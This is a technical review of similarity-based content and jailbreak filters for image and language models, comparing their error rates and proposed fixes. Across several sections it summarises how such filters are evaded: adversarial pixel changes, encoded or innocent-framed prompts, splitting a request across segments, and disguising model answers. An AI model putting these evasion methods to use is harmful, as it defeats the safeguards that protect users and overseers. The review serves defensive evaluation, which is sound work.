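The eight blocked images show that the filter can treat one person differently from others, and they suggest why. They can't be used to estimate how often the filter blocks harmless images, because the researchers reported this subject after noticing the problem. Even for that one prompt, with a sample of 15, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. Estimating the overall rate requires images chosen without knowing whether the filter blocks them.

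Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran the filter on more than 11,000 photographs from each of three public collections, all of which they treated as harmless. They also tested a trained embedding classifier that uses CLIP. The false positive rates were:

| Photographs | Similarity filter | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without people | 1.1% | 0.01% |
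| With people, MSCOCO | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| With people, GCC | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Women only, GCC | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Men only, GCC | 4.1% | 0.7% |

The similarity filter was therefore far less biased by gender than the trained classifier, but worse on pictures without people. It flagged some photographs of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, apparently because of their shapes, while the trained classifier passed the pictures that showed only food. These were real photographs, so the rates may differ for generated images.

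Leu and colleagues did not measure how often the filter misses explicit images, partly because they had no reliable set of such images and partly for ethical reasons. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It labels about 10,000 images as safe or unsafe in 11 categories, one of which the filter covers. In that category the filter's F1 score was 0.785, compared with 0.624 to 0.757 for three trained image classifiers and 0.847 for GPT-4V, a much larger general-purpose model. This is a good result for a filter that uses 17 phrases and no training. However, it scored 0.833 on real images and only 0.727 on AI-generated ones, the kind it was built to check. A classifier trained on generated images scored 0.815 on the AI-generated images.

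Qu and colleagues also made tiny changes to images that the filter had classified correctly. Random noise had almost no effect, but the strongest of three optimised changes reduced the filter's accuracy to 0%. The accuracy of the trained image classifiers also fell to nearly 0%. The attack requires full access to the classifier and direct control of the pixels. Someone can control the pixels directly when uploading a picture to a website, but not when typing a prompt.

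*Disciplined Diffusion* also tested the 2022 filter on four sets of prompts that tend to produce explicit images. The filter removed 71% to 75% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet, an automatic tool, could find. These figures are approximate because NudeNet had the lowest F1 score in Qu and colleagues' comparison.

### Documentation and disclosure

Rando and colleagues argue that keeping the filter's concepts secret did more harm than good. Developers who built applications on Stable Diffusion could not see that the filter ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a check for it. Users could still evade the filter with detailed scenes, without knowing which concepts it blocked.

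When the researchers reported their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers considered this concern valid but insufficient.

The researchers recommend that companies document their safety measures openly, keep a current public list of known weaknesses, and have a security policy and a named contact for people who find problems. They also favour releasing models in stages. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, did this only briefly. It released the model to the public 12 days after announcing a release for researchers, and the filter was added to the code only three days before the public release. The researchers expect removing unsuitable images from the training data to prevent more misuse than any filter on the output.

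The 2022 audit revealed the 17 concepts, but in 2024 Leu and colleagues still wrote that nobody had.

### Scoring several neighbours instead of one

*Disciplined Diffusion*, from May 2026, describes a system meant to correct the weaknesses of comparing a prompt with one concept at a time. The system works on the prompt's CLIP embedding, before any image exists. A small trained network projects the embedding into a new space, where harmful and harmless prompts should lie further apart. The system then finds the 11 nearest stored prompts of each kind and combines their cosine similarities to the new prompt into two numbers. A second trained network computes a safety score from these numbers.

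If the prompt's score is in the unsafe range, the system still generates the image but blurs the regions that most resemble the harmful neighbours. The designers chose this over blocking because attackers can learn from refusals which prompts the filter catches.

The tests used thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25 on four fixed sets of prompts. A prompt counted as a bypass if the final image was still harmful.

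| Prompts | Flagged at 0.05 | Flagged at 0.25 | Bypass at 0.05 | Bypass at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a public image gallery | 98% | 91% | 14% | 18% |
| Optimised, ordinary words | 99% | 98% | 18% | 19% |
| Optimised, nonsense words | 99% | 98% | 20% | 24% |
| Captions of explicit images | 94% | 91% | 17% | 20% |

The threshold seems to matter little, but the table is hard to interpret. The 2022 filter decided which final images were harmful, so the harmful images it misses affect the bypass rates. According to the text, a lower threshold flags more prompts, as in the table, but the published formula implies the opposite. The share of captions flagged also fell from 94% to 92% and then rose to 93% as the threshold increased, which cannot happen if the captions and their scores stay the same.

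Another test conflicts with the high flag rates. When the designers blocked flagged prompts instead of blurring the images, the system removed only 74.5% of the exposed body parts on one set of optimised prompts. Blocking 98% or 99% of the prompts should have brought that figure close to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many harmless prompts the system flags. Images from everyday captions matched their captions almost as well as before (an average cosine of 0.245 instead of 0.246), so the system probably leaves most of those images unchanged, but everyday captions are much easier to handle than harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The learned projection raised the share of exposed body parts removed from 83.2% to 92.8%, which is the clearest evidence for the design. Nobody optimised prompts against the new system, so its resistance to adaptive attacks is unknown.

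### Text filters with a stated similarity rule

Documentation from three makers of AI gateways, which pass an organisation's prompts to language models, describes filters that compare prompts with lists of blocked and allowed phrases. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* uses cosine similarity with a default threshold of 0.65. Kong's *Use AI Semantic Prompt Guard plugin to govern your LLM traffic* also specifies cosine similarity and gives an example with ten blocked and ten allowed topics. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* describes the same kind of filter, with no default threshold, for its AISIX gateway. AISIX scores each user message separately because a short attack in a long conversation would otherwise get a low score.

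A filter that has only a blocked list normally passes an attack unlike anything on that list. With an allowed list, the filter blocks such an attack unless it resembles a permitted topic. However, it may also block a harmless message such as "ok, thanks".

Other products sound similar but work differently. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* is a random forest trained on embeddings, and Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* uses a classification model. Microsoft describes its rapid custom categories as embedding search with "a lightweight classifier", but doesn't give a formula or threshold. Results for similarity detectors may not apply to these products.

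### The vendors' own tests

Arize, which makes AI monitoring software, offers a text filter that splits each prompt into chunks and blocks the prompt if any chunk has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a stored attack. In a post on the company's website, Gilhuly and a co-author report that the filter, which stores ten examples by default, missed 13.6% of 656 jailbreaks and flagged 14.0% of 2,000 ordinary prompts. They do not say whether the test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the stored examples. At these error rates, if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about one flag in 160 would be correct.

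In September 2026, API7 tested five encoders, as reported in its *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, using four stored examples for each of five policies on subjects such as weapons and jailbreaks. For each encoder, it chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of 40 harmless prompts. The table shows recall on three types of attack in English, with 15 prompts of each type. The last column combines these three types with two others, indirect requests and rewrites with the same intent.

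| Encoder | Threshold | Close paraphrases | Role-play | Unrelated wording | All 75 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.47 | 100% | 27% | 20% | 47% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.43 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 63% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.67 | 100% | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.63 | 100% | 40% | 20% | 59% |
| bge-m3 | 0.61 | 100% | 40% | 13% | 49% |

The filter caught every close paraphrase, but with four of the five encoders it missed most attacks that pursued the same goal in unrelated words. Google's encoder did much better, which suggests the choice of encoder can matter more than it did in Alanova and colleagues' tests. But the samples are small, and the 13% is only two attacks out of 15. The company also set each threshold on the same 40 harmless prompts it used to measure false positives.

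A default threshold is risky. In the same results, half the attacks scored 0.448 or less with text-embedding-3-small, so a threshold of 0.65 would have missed most of them.

API7 advises customers not to rely on a similarity filter alone for an important policy. Its gateway lets them test sample prompts and logs each screened request's score and closest stored example. Blocked callers see neither, so operators can inspect the filter without revealing its contents to attackers. This largely addresses Rando and colleagues' complaint about undocumented filters.

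Neither company's test measures how many attacks get through in customers' traffic. The documentation from Kong, Microsoft and Cloudflare gives no error rates and describes no incidents, though a company would be unlikely to list its product's failures in a setup guide. Missed attacks are also harder to notice than false positives, because users may complain when a harmless prompt is blocked, but attackers have no reason to report a success.

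## Which changes make these detectors harder to evade?

Several changes fix particular weaknesses in similarity detectors, but most have been tested only on fixed lists of attacks. The main exception is a layered system from Anthropic that testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to break, but that system contains no similarity detector. Larger reference sets, retraining on a detector's own labels and standard remedies for dataset shortcuts have brought limited gains. The detector based on neighbour ranks has faced adaptive attacks only from its own designers.

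### Subtracting the shared mean

All embeddings from an encoder share a common component, and a prompt whose embedding contains unusually little of it can score below the threshold even if the prompt closely resembles a stored attack. Mu and Viswanath proposed a correction for word vectors that also works on whole texts. The operator averages the embeddings of many ordinary texts, subtracts that average from every prompt and reference embedding, and scales the results back to length 1.

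Suppose the shared part accounts for half the squared length of a stored attack's embedding, and the average embedding is $0.707u$, where $u$ is the shared direction. In a very short harmful prompt, the shared part might account for only 0.3 of the squared length, which makes the embedding $0.548u+0.837g$, where $g$ is the direction specific to the prompt. Subtracting the average leaves $-0.159u+0.837g$, which has length 0.852. If the specific parts of the prompt and the stored attack have a cosine of 0.4, the score after subtraction is $0.837\times 0.4/0.852\approx 0.39$. The table compares this prompt with two others.

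| Prompt | Shared part | Cosine of specific parts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, typical length | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Harmful, very short | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Harmless, long | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Before the correction, any threshold that catches the short harmful prompt also flags the harmless one. After it, a threshold of 0.3 separates them. The operator has to choose a new threshold because the old one of 0.66 would miss both attacks.

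How much subtracting the average helps depends on how much the shared part varies between texts. If it were the same in every text, subtraction would lower all the scores but leave their order unchanged, so the AUC would stay the same. Subtraction also has little to correct in an encoder such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose shared part is only about 4%. The average should come from ordinary text, because subtracting the average of the stored attacks would also remove what the attacks have in common, which the detector needs.

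These shares are invented, so the example doesn't show how much the correction would improve a real detector. The correction also wouldn't do much against optimised prompts, since an attacker who knows the average can calculate the corrected score and lower that instead.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

General-purpose encoders arrange texts by subject and style, so harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject can be close together. Qiu and Li fine-tuned an encoder to separate them, using about 16,000 pairs of examples for each dataset. Training moved pairs with the same label closer together and mixed pairs further apart. Their detector then compares a new prompt with the averages of harmful and harmless clusters, called prototypes.

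They compared this rule with logistic regression on the same fine-tuned embeddings. The table gives accuracy on four datasets, each with its own fine-tuned encoder.

| Dataset | Prototypes, original encoder | Prototypes, fine-tuned encoder | Logistic regression, fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 79.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 78.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTailsQA | 71.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
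| TomGibbs | 71.8% | 89.7% | 95.3% |

On the first two datasets, the prototypes came within 0.30 percentage points of the trained classifier, or about 24 of the 8,154 prompts in WildGuardMix. So most of the improvement came from the encoder rather than the rule that used its output. The prototypes still flagged about 5% of harmless prompts on both datasets, and Qiu and Li don't report recall at a stricter limit.

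The gains from fine-tuning were smaller when a detector was tested on a dataset it had not been trained on. Across 12 such transfers, the prototypes averaged 71.9% accuracy and logistic regression 70.3%. In two of the transfers, the training and test datasets shared prompts. Without those two transfers, the averages were 68.0% and 66.1%. Across all 12, the prototypes missed 26% of harmful examples and flagged 33% of harmless ones. Much of what fine-tuning taught the encoder about separating harmful from harmless text seems to have applied only to the training dataset.

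Qiu and Li also trained the encoder to separate groups of harmful prompts from one another. The groups became more distinct, but after five rounds the prototypes' AUC on WildGuardMix had fallen from 0.986 to 0.961, probably because the extra training no longer focused on the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

Fine-tuning also removes one of the similarity detector's advantages, which is that it needs few labelled examples. The WildGuardMix version needed nearly 16,000. WildJailbreak contains adversarial prompts, but nobody optimised prompts to evade the new detector.

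### Decoding disguised text

*Reflex-Guard* uses fixed patterns to find text encoded in formats such as Base64, and decodes it before computing the embedding. It also looks for runs of meaningless tokens, which optimised jailbreaks often contain, but leaves them in the text because they can help reveal an attack.

At its default threshold of 0.25, the classifier caught all 100 encoded prompts and all 60 prompts with token noise. But it caught none of the 60 prompts that rewrote a harmful request to fit an innocent-looking frame, such as a research scenario. These prompts contain nothing to decode, and much of the embedding reflects the frame.

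The designers say that lowering the threshold to 0.03 catches all 60 restructured prompts without any false positives, but their other figures contradict this. Most of those prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so the classifier would still miss them at 0.03. The designers also report that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, but the classifier's precision and recall imply that roughly one in 20 scored above 0.25. The claim about the lower threshold is therefore unreliable, although the reported scores are consistent with the classifier missing the restructured prompts at its default threshold.

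A detector that catches all 60 test prompts could still have a true miss rate of nearly 5%. The designers did not test an attacker who knows the encoder or classifier, and decoding helps only with encodings that they anticipated. Unusual disguises do hinder the attacker, because the protected model also has to interpret them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two disguises to difficult science questions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

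### Scoring segments instead of whole prompts

A short attack in a long document barely changes the embedding of the whole text. If the detector splits the document and scores each segment separately, an exact copy of a stored attack scores 1 no matter how long the document is, provided the split keeps the attack in one piece.

ActiveFence's *SPIRE* (2025) describes a commercial filter of this kind. A language model extracts short passages from known attacks, and another checks that each passage is harmful by itself. This keeps out phrases that also appear in fiction or teaching material. The filter compares each segment of a new prompt with its closest stored passage. It flags the prompt if the cosine is high, and sends borderline matches to a slower model that reads both texts together. The company reports these results:

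| Test prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts with an exact copy of a stored passage | 100% |
| Ordinary prompts with a similar passage | 81.7% |
| Translated passages | 72.3% |
| Ordinary prompts | 0.5% |

All the attacks in this table are variants of passages already in the reference set, and ActiveFence doesn't say how many prompts it tested. In a separate test meant to be more realistic, the filter caught only 17% of attacks. It caught 60% after the company added passages from the same dataset's training examples. ActiveFence presents the filter as an addition to other detectors and leaves out attacks those detectors already catch. It reports no adaptive test.

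Scoring segments also creates more chances for a false positive, because one bad match is enough to flag a whole document. If the detector flags a harmless segment with probability $p$, and errors on different segments are independent, it flags a harmless document of $k$ segments with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Segments | Documents flagged if $p$ is 0.5% | $p$ needed to flag 1% of documents |
|---|---|---|
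| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.01% |

Segments of one document resemble one another, so errors tend to cluster and the real rates should be lower than these, though they can still be high. When Qiu and Li tested complete prompts from TomGibbs, logistic regression flagged 10.7% of the harmless ones and the prototypes flagged 11.0%. They then replayed the same material as conversations, scored each message separately with the same threshold, and counted a conversation as blocked if the detector flagged any message. Logistic regression blocked every harmless conversation, and the prototypes blocked 51%. Scoring each message together with the earlier ones reduced the prototypes' rate to 22% but made no difference to logistic regression.

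Part of that increase probably occurred because single messages look different from complete prompts. An operator who scores segments should therefore set the threshold on segmented traffic, using documents of realistic length.

Attackers can also exploit the splitting by spreading a harmful request over several segments, each of which may look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers had evaded Anthropic's earlier input filter this way, although that filter did not use similarity. Scoring the whole prompt as well as its segments partly fixes this problem but causes a few more false positives.

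### Measuring drift from a clean version

A detector could avoid the need for similar stored attacks by comparing each prompt with a cleaned-up version of itself. If removing any hidden instructions changes the embedding a lot, the prompt probably contained some. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, measure this change as

$$\text{drift}(x,x')=1-\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

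where $x$ is the prompt and $x'$ is the clean version. They tested the method on emails containing prompt injections, with clean versions written by the language model GPT-3.5. The test set had 51,603 pairs. In half of them both texts were clean, and in the other half one contained an injection.

The method caught about 95% of the injections with three of the four encoders and 82% with the smallest. Overall accuracy ranged from 90.8% to 95.6%. The exact false positive rates are uncertain because the stated rates range from 1.7% to 5.5%, while the accuracy and recall figures imply rates between 0.3% and 4.1%.

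The researchers fine-tuned all four encoders on pairs from the same collection of emails, although the name "zero-shot" suggests that the method needs no training examples. The encoders had therefore already learned what GPT-3.5's edits to these kinds of attack look like. Results might differ for new types of attack or for clean versions written by another model.

The test used pairs prepared in advance, but a real service would also have to produce the clean version of each incoming prompt by running it through a language model. This takes much more computation than calculating the cosine and exposes that model to the injection. If the model fails to remove the hidden instructions, the two versions stay similar and the prompt passes.

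A short injection has little effect on a long text's embedding, so it is hard to detect by measuring drift, just as it is hard to find in a whole-prompt embedding. Suppose a text's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, and any two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.35. Removing one of two sentences then gives a drift (one minus cosine similarity) of 0.18, but removing one of 20 gives only 0.002, which is less than ordinary rewording would usually cause. The test emails averaged about 1,750 characters, so the fine-tuned encoders must have picked up more than this simple model predicts.

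Nobody optimised an attack against the drift score. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the embeddings directly, and they recommend the method as a first defence.

### Training against a modelled adversary

A developer can simulate adaptive attackers during training. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a game in which the developer chooses a classifier and a simulated adversary then changes some of the training examples to evade it. The developer looks for the classifier that performs best after these changes.

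If the adversary can make any change it likes, it may turn its examples into nonsense, and the classifier then prepares for attacks that nobody would send. The researchers prevent this with a limit on cosine similarity. If $x^0$ is the embedding of an original example and $x$ is the changed version, the adversary must satisfy

$$\cos(x,x^0)\ge\delta$$

A one-line spam email illustrates the idea. A rewording with the same message had a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the original, while a string of random letters scored 0.735. A minimum similarity of 0.9 would allow the rewording and rule out the random letters.

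The tests used spam emails and fake product reviews rather than jailbreaks. The researchers trained on the earliest 2,000 examples in each collection and tested on later years, so that the spam had time to change. Their classifier did better than ordinary logistic regression in every test year. However, they appear to have picked the best settings separately for each year, which a developer could not do in advance. Across typical runs, modelling the adversary changed the classifier's score by about 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

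With the limit, the classifier's results varied much less over 100 random starting points than those of a classifier trained against an unrestricted adversary. The loosest limit, a cosine of 0.9, consistently gave the worst typical results. For their main comparison of consistency, the researchers used 0.999, which allows a movement of only 2.6 degrees. Their own example of a realistic rewording has a cosine of 0.992 and would break this limit, although they measured it with a smaller version of the encoder.

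The simulated adversary changes embeddings directly, so it may create embeddings that no text would produce. A real attacker can change only the text, but can often move the embedding much further. The method also needs a classifier with adjustable weights, which a detector with a fixed encoder and stored references lacks. A developer would have to apply the same idea to the encoder's training. Benfield and colleagues tested the method on naturally changing data, without a live attacker, so it remains unclear whether the training would help against someone targeting the finished classifier.

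### Combining two filters

An operator can also put a similarity detector alongside another filter and block a prompt if either one flags it. Suppose filters A and B each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, A misses 100. The number that also get past B depends on how far the two filters make the same mistakes:

| Of the attacks that A misses, B also misses | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|
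| 10% (independent errors) | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (the same errors) | 10% |

The joint miss rate is 1% only if B misses the attacks that get past A at the same rate as it misses attacks in general. Two similarity detectors with the same reference set are unlikely to meet that condition, because an attack unlike anything in the set tends to score low in both. Filters that use different information are more likely to meet it. False positives also add up, so two filters that each flag 1% of harmless prompts may together flag nearly 2%.

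A cascade saves computation by running a lightweight filter on every prompt and a stronger one only on the prompts that the first filter flags. An attack passes if either filter misses it. Filters A and B, which each miss 10% of attacks alone, would miss 19% in a cascade if their errors were independent ($1-0.9\times 0.9$). The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging prompts. It can flag many harmless ones because the second stage clears most of them.

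A similarity detector takes little enough compute to be the first stage of a cascade, but it may miss too many attacks. With a quarter of its references, Alanova and colleagues' filter caught 17% of the attacks in Aegis 2.0 and flagged 5.5% of the harmless prompts. A cascade that passed only the flagged prompts to a second stage would miss at least 83% of those attacks, however good the second stage was. On Safe-Guard, the filter with its full reference set caught 94% of attacks and flagged only 1.8% of harmless prompts, so a cascade could work well there.

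The first stage could also check a conversation's subject instead of looking for an attack. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect whether a conversation is about biology, and runs a more computationally intensive check only if it is. A similarity detector may be better at recognizing subjects than attacks, because embeddings represent subjects more reliably than harm.

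### Anthropic's layered system

The best-tested cascade protects Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is an activation probe that reads the model's hidden states while the model answers. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned language model checks the exchange. The system then averages the two scores with nearly equal weights, so a clear result from one stage can make up for an uncertain one from the other.

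The system replaced an earlier version that had separate filters for prompts and replies. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the earlier version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, starting with their own implementation of the earlier version. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack strategy got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

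| Design | Computation, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

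The final design sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it, and none found a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. This is much stronger evidence than a static test because the testers adapted their attacks to the system. But they found only one vulnerability, which is too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the new system were only as robust as the earlier design, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in that many attempts about 12% of the time.

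The researchers also compared the filters' errors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for averaging on the same test data, so the benefit may be slightly overstated.

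### Why adaptive attackers undermine independence

The correlation between two filters' errors on a fixed set of attacks applies to attackers who choose prompts without regard to the filters. An adaptive attacker instead searches for prompts that pass both. This search takes longer if the filters share 1% of their misses rather than 10%, but the attacker needs to finish it only once.

Attackers got past Anthropic's earlier design by scattering the request to evade the prompt filter and having the model disguise its answer to evade the reply filter. They could use both tricks in the same prompt. Reading the prompt and reply together made this harder, because an answer in code looks more suspicious beside the instructions for the code. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks (strategies that consistently work on most of the target questions) for the cascade of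 two classifiers, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

More recent changes to Anthropic's safeguards have also followed new attacks and complaints about false positives. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the technique the classifier was built to stop. A month later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

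Anthropic also checks conversations after the model has replied. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the safety of each conversation it has just had. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labelled high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. The assessment comes too late to block the reply, but since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.
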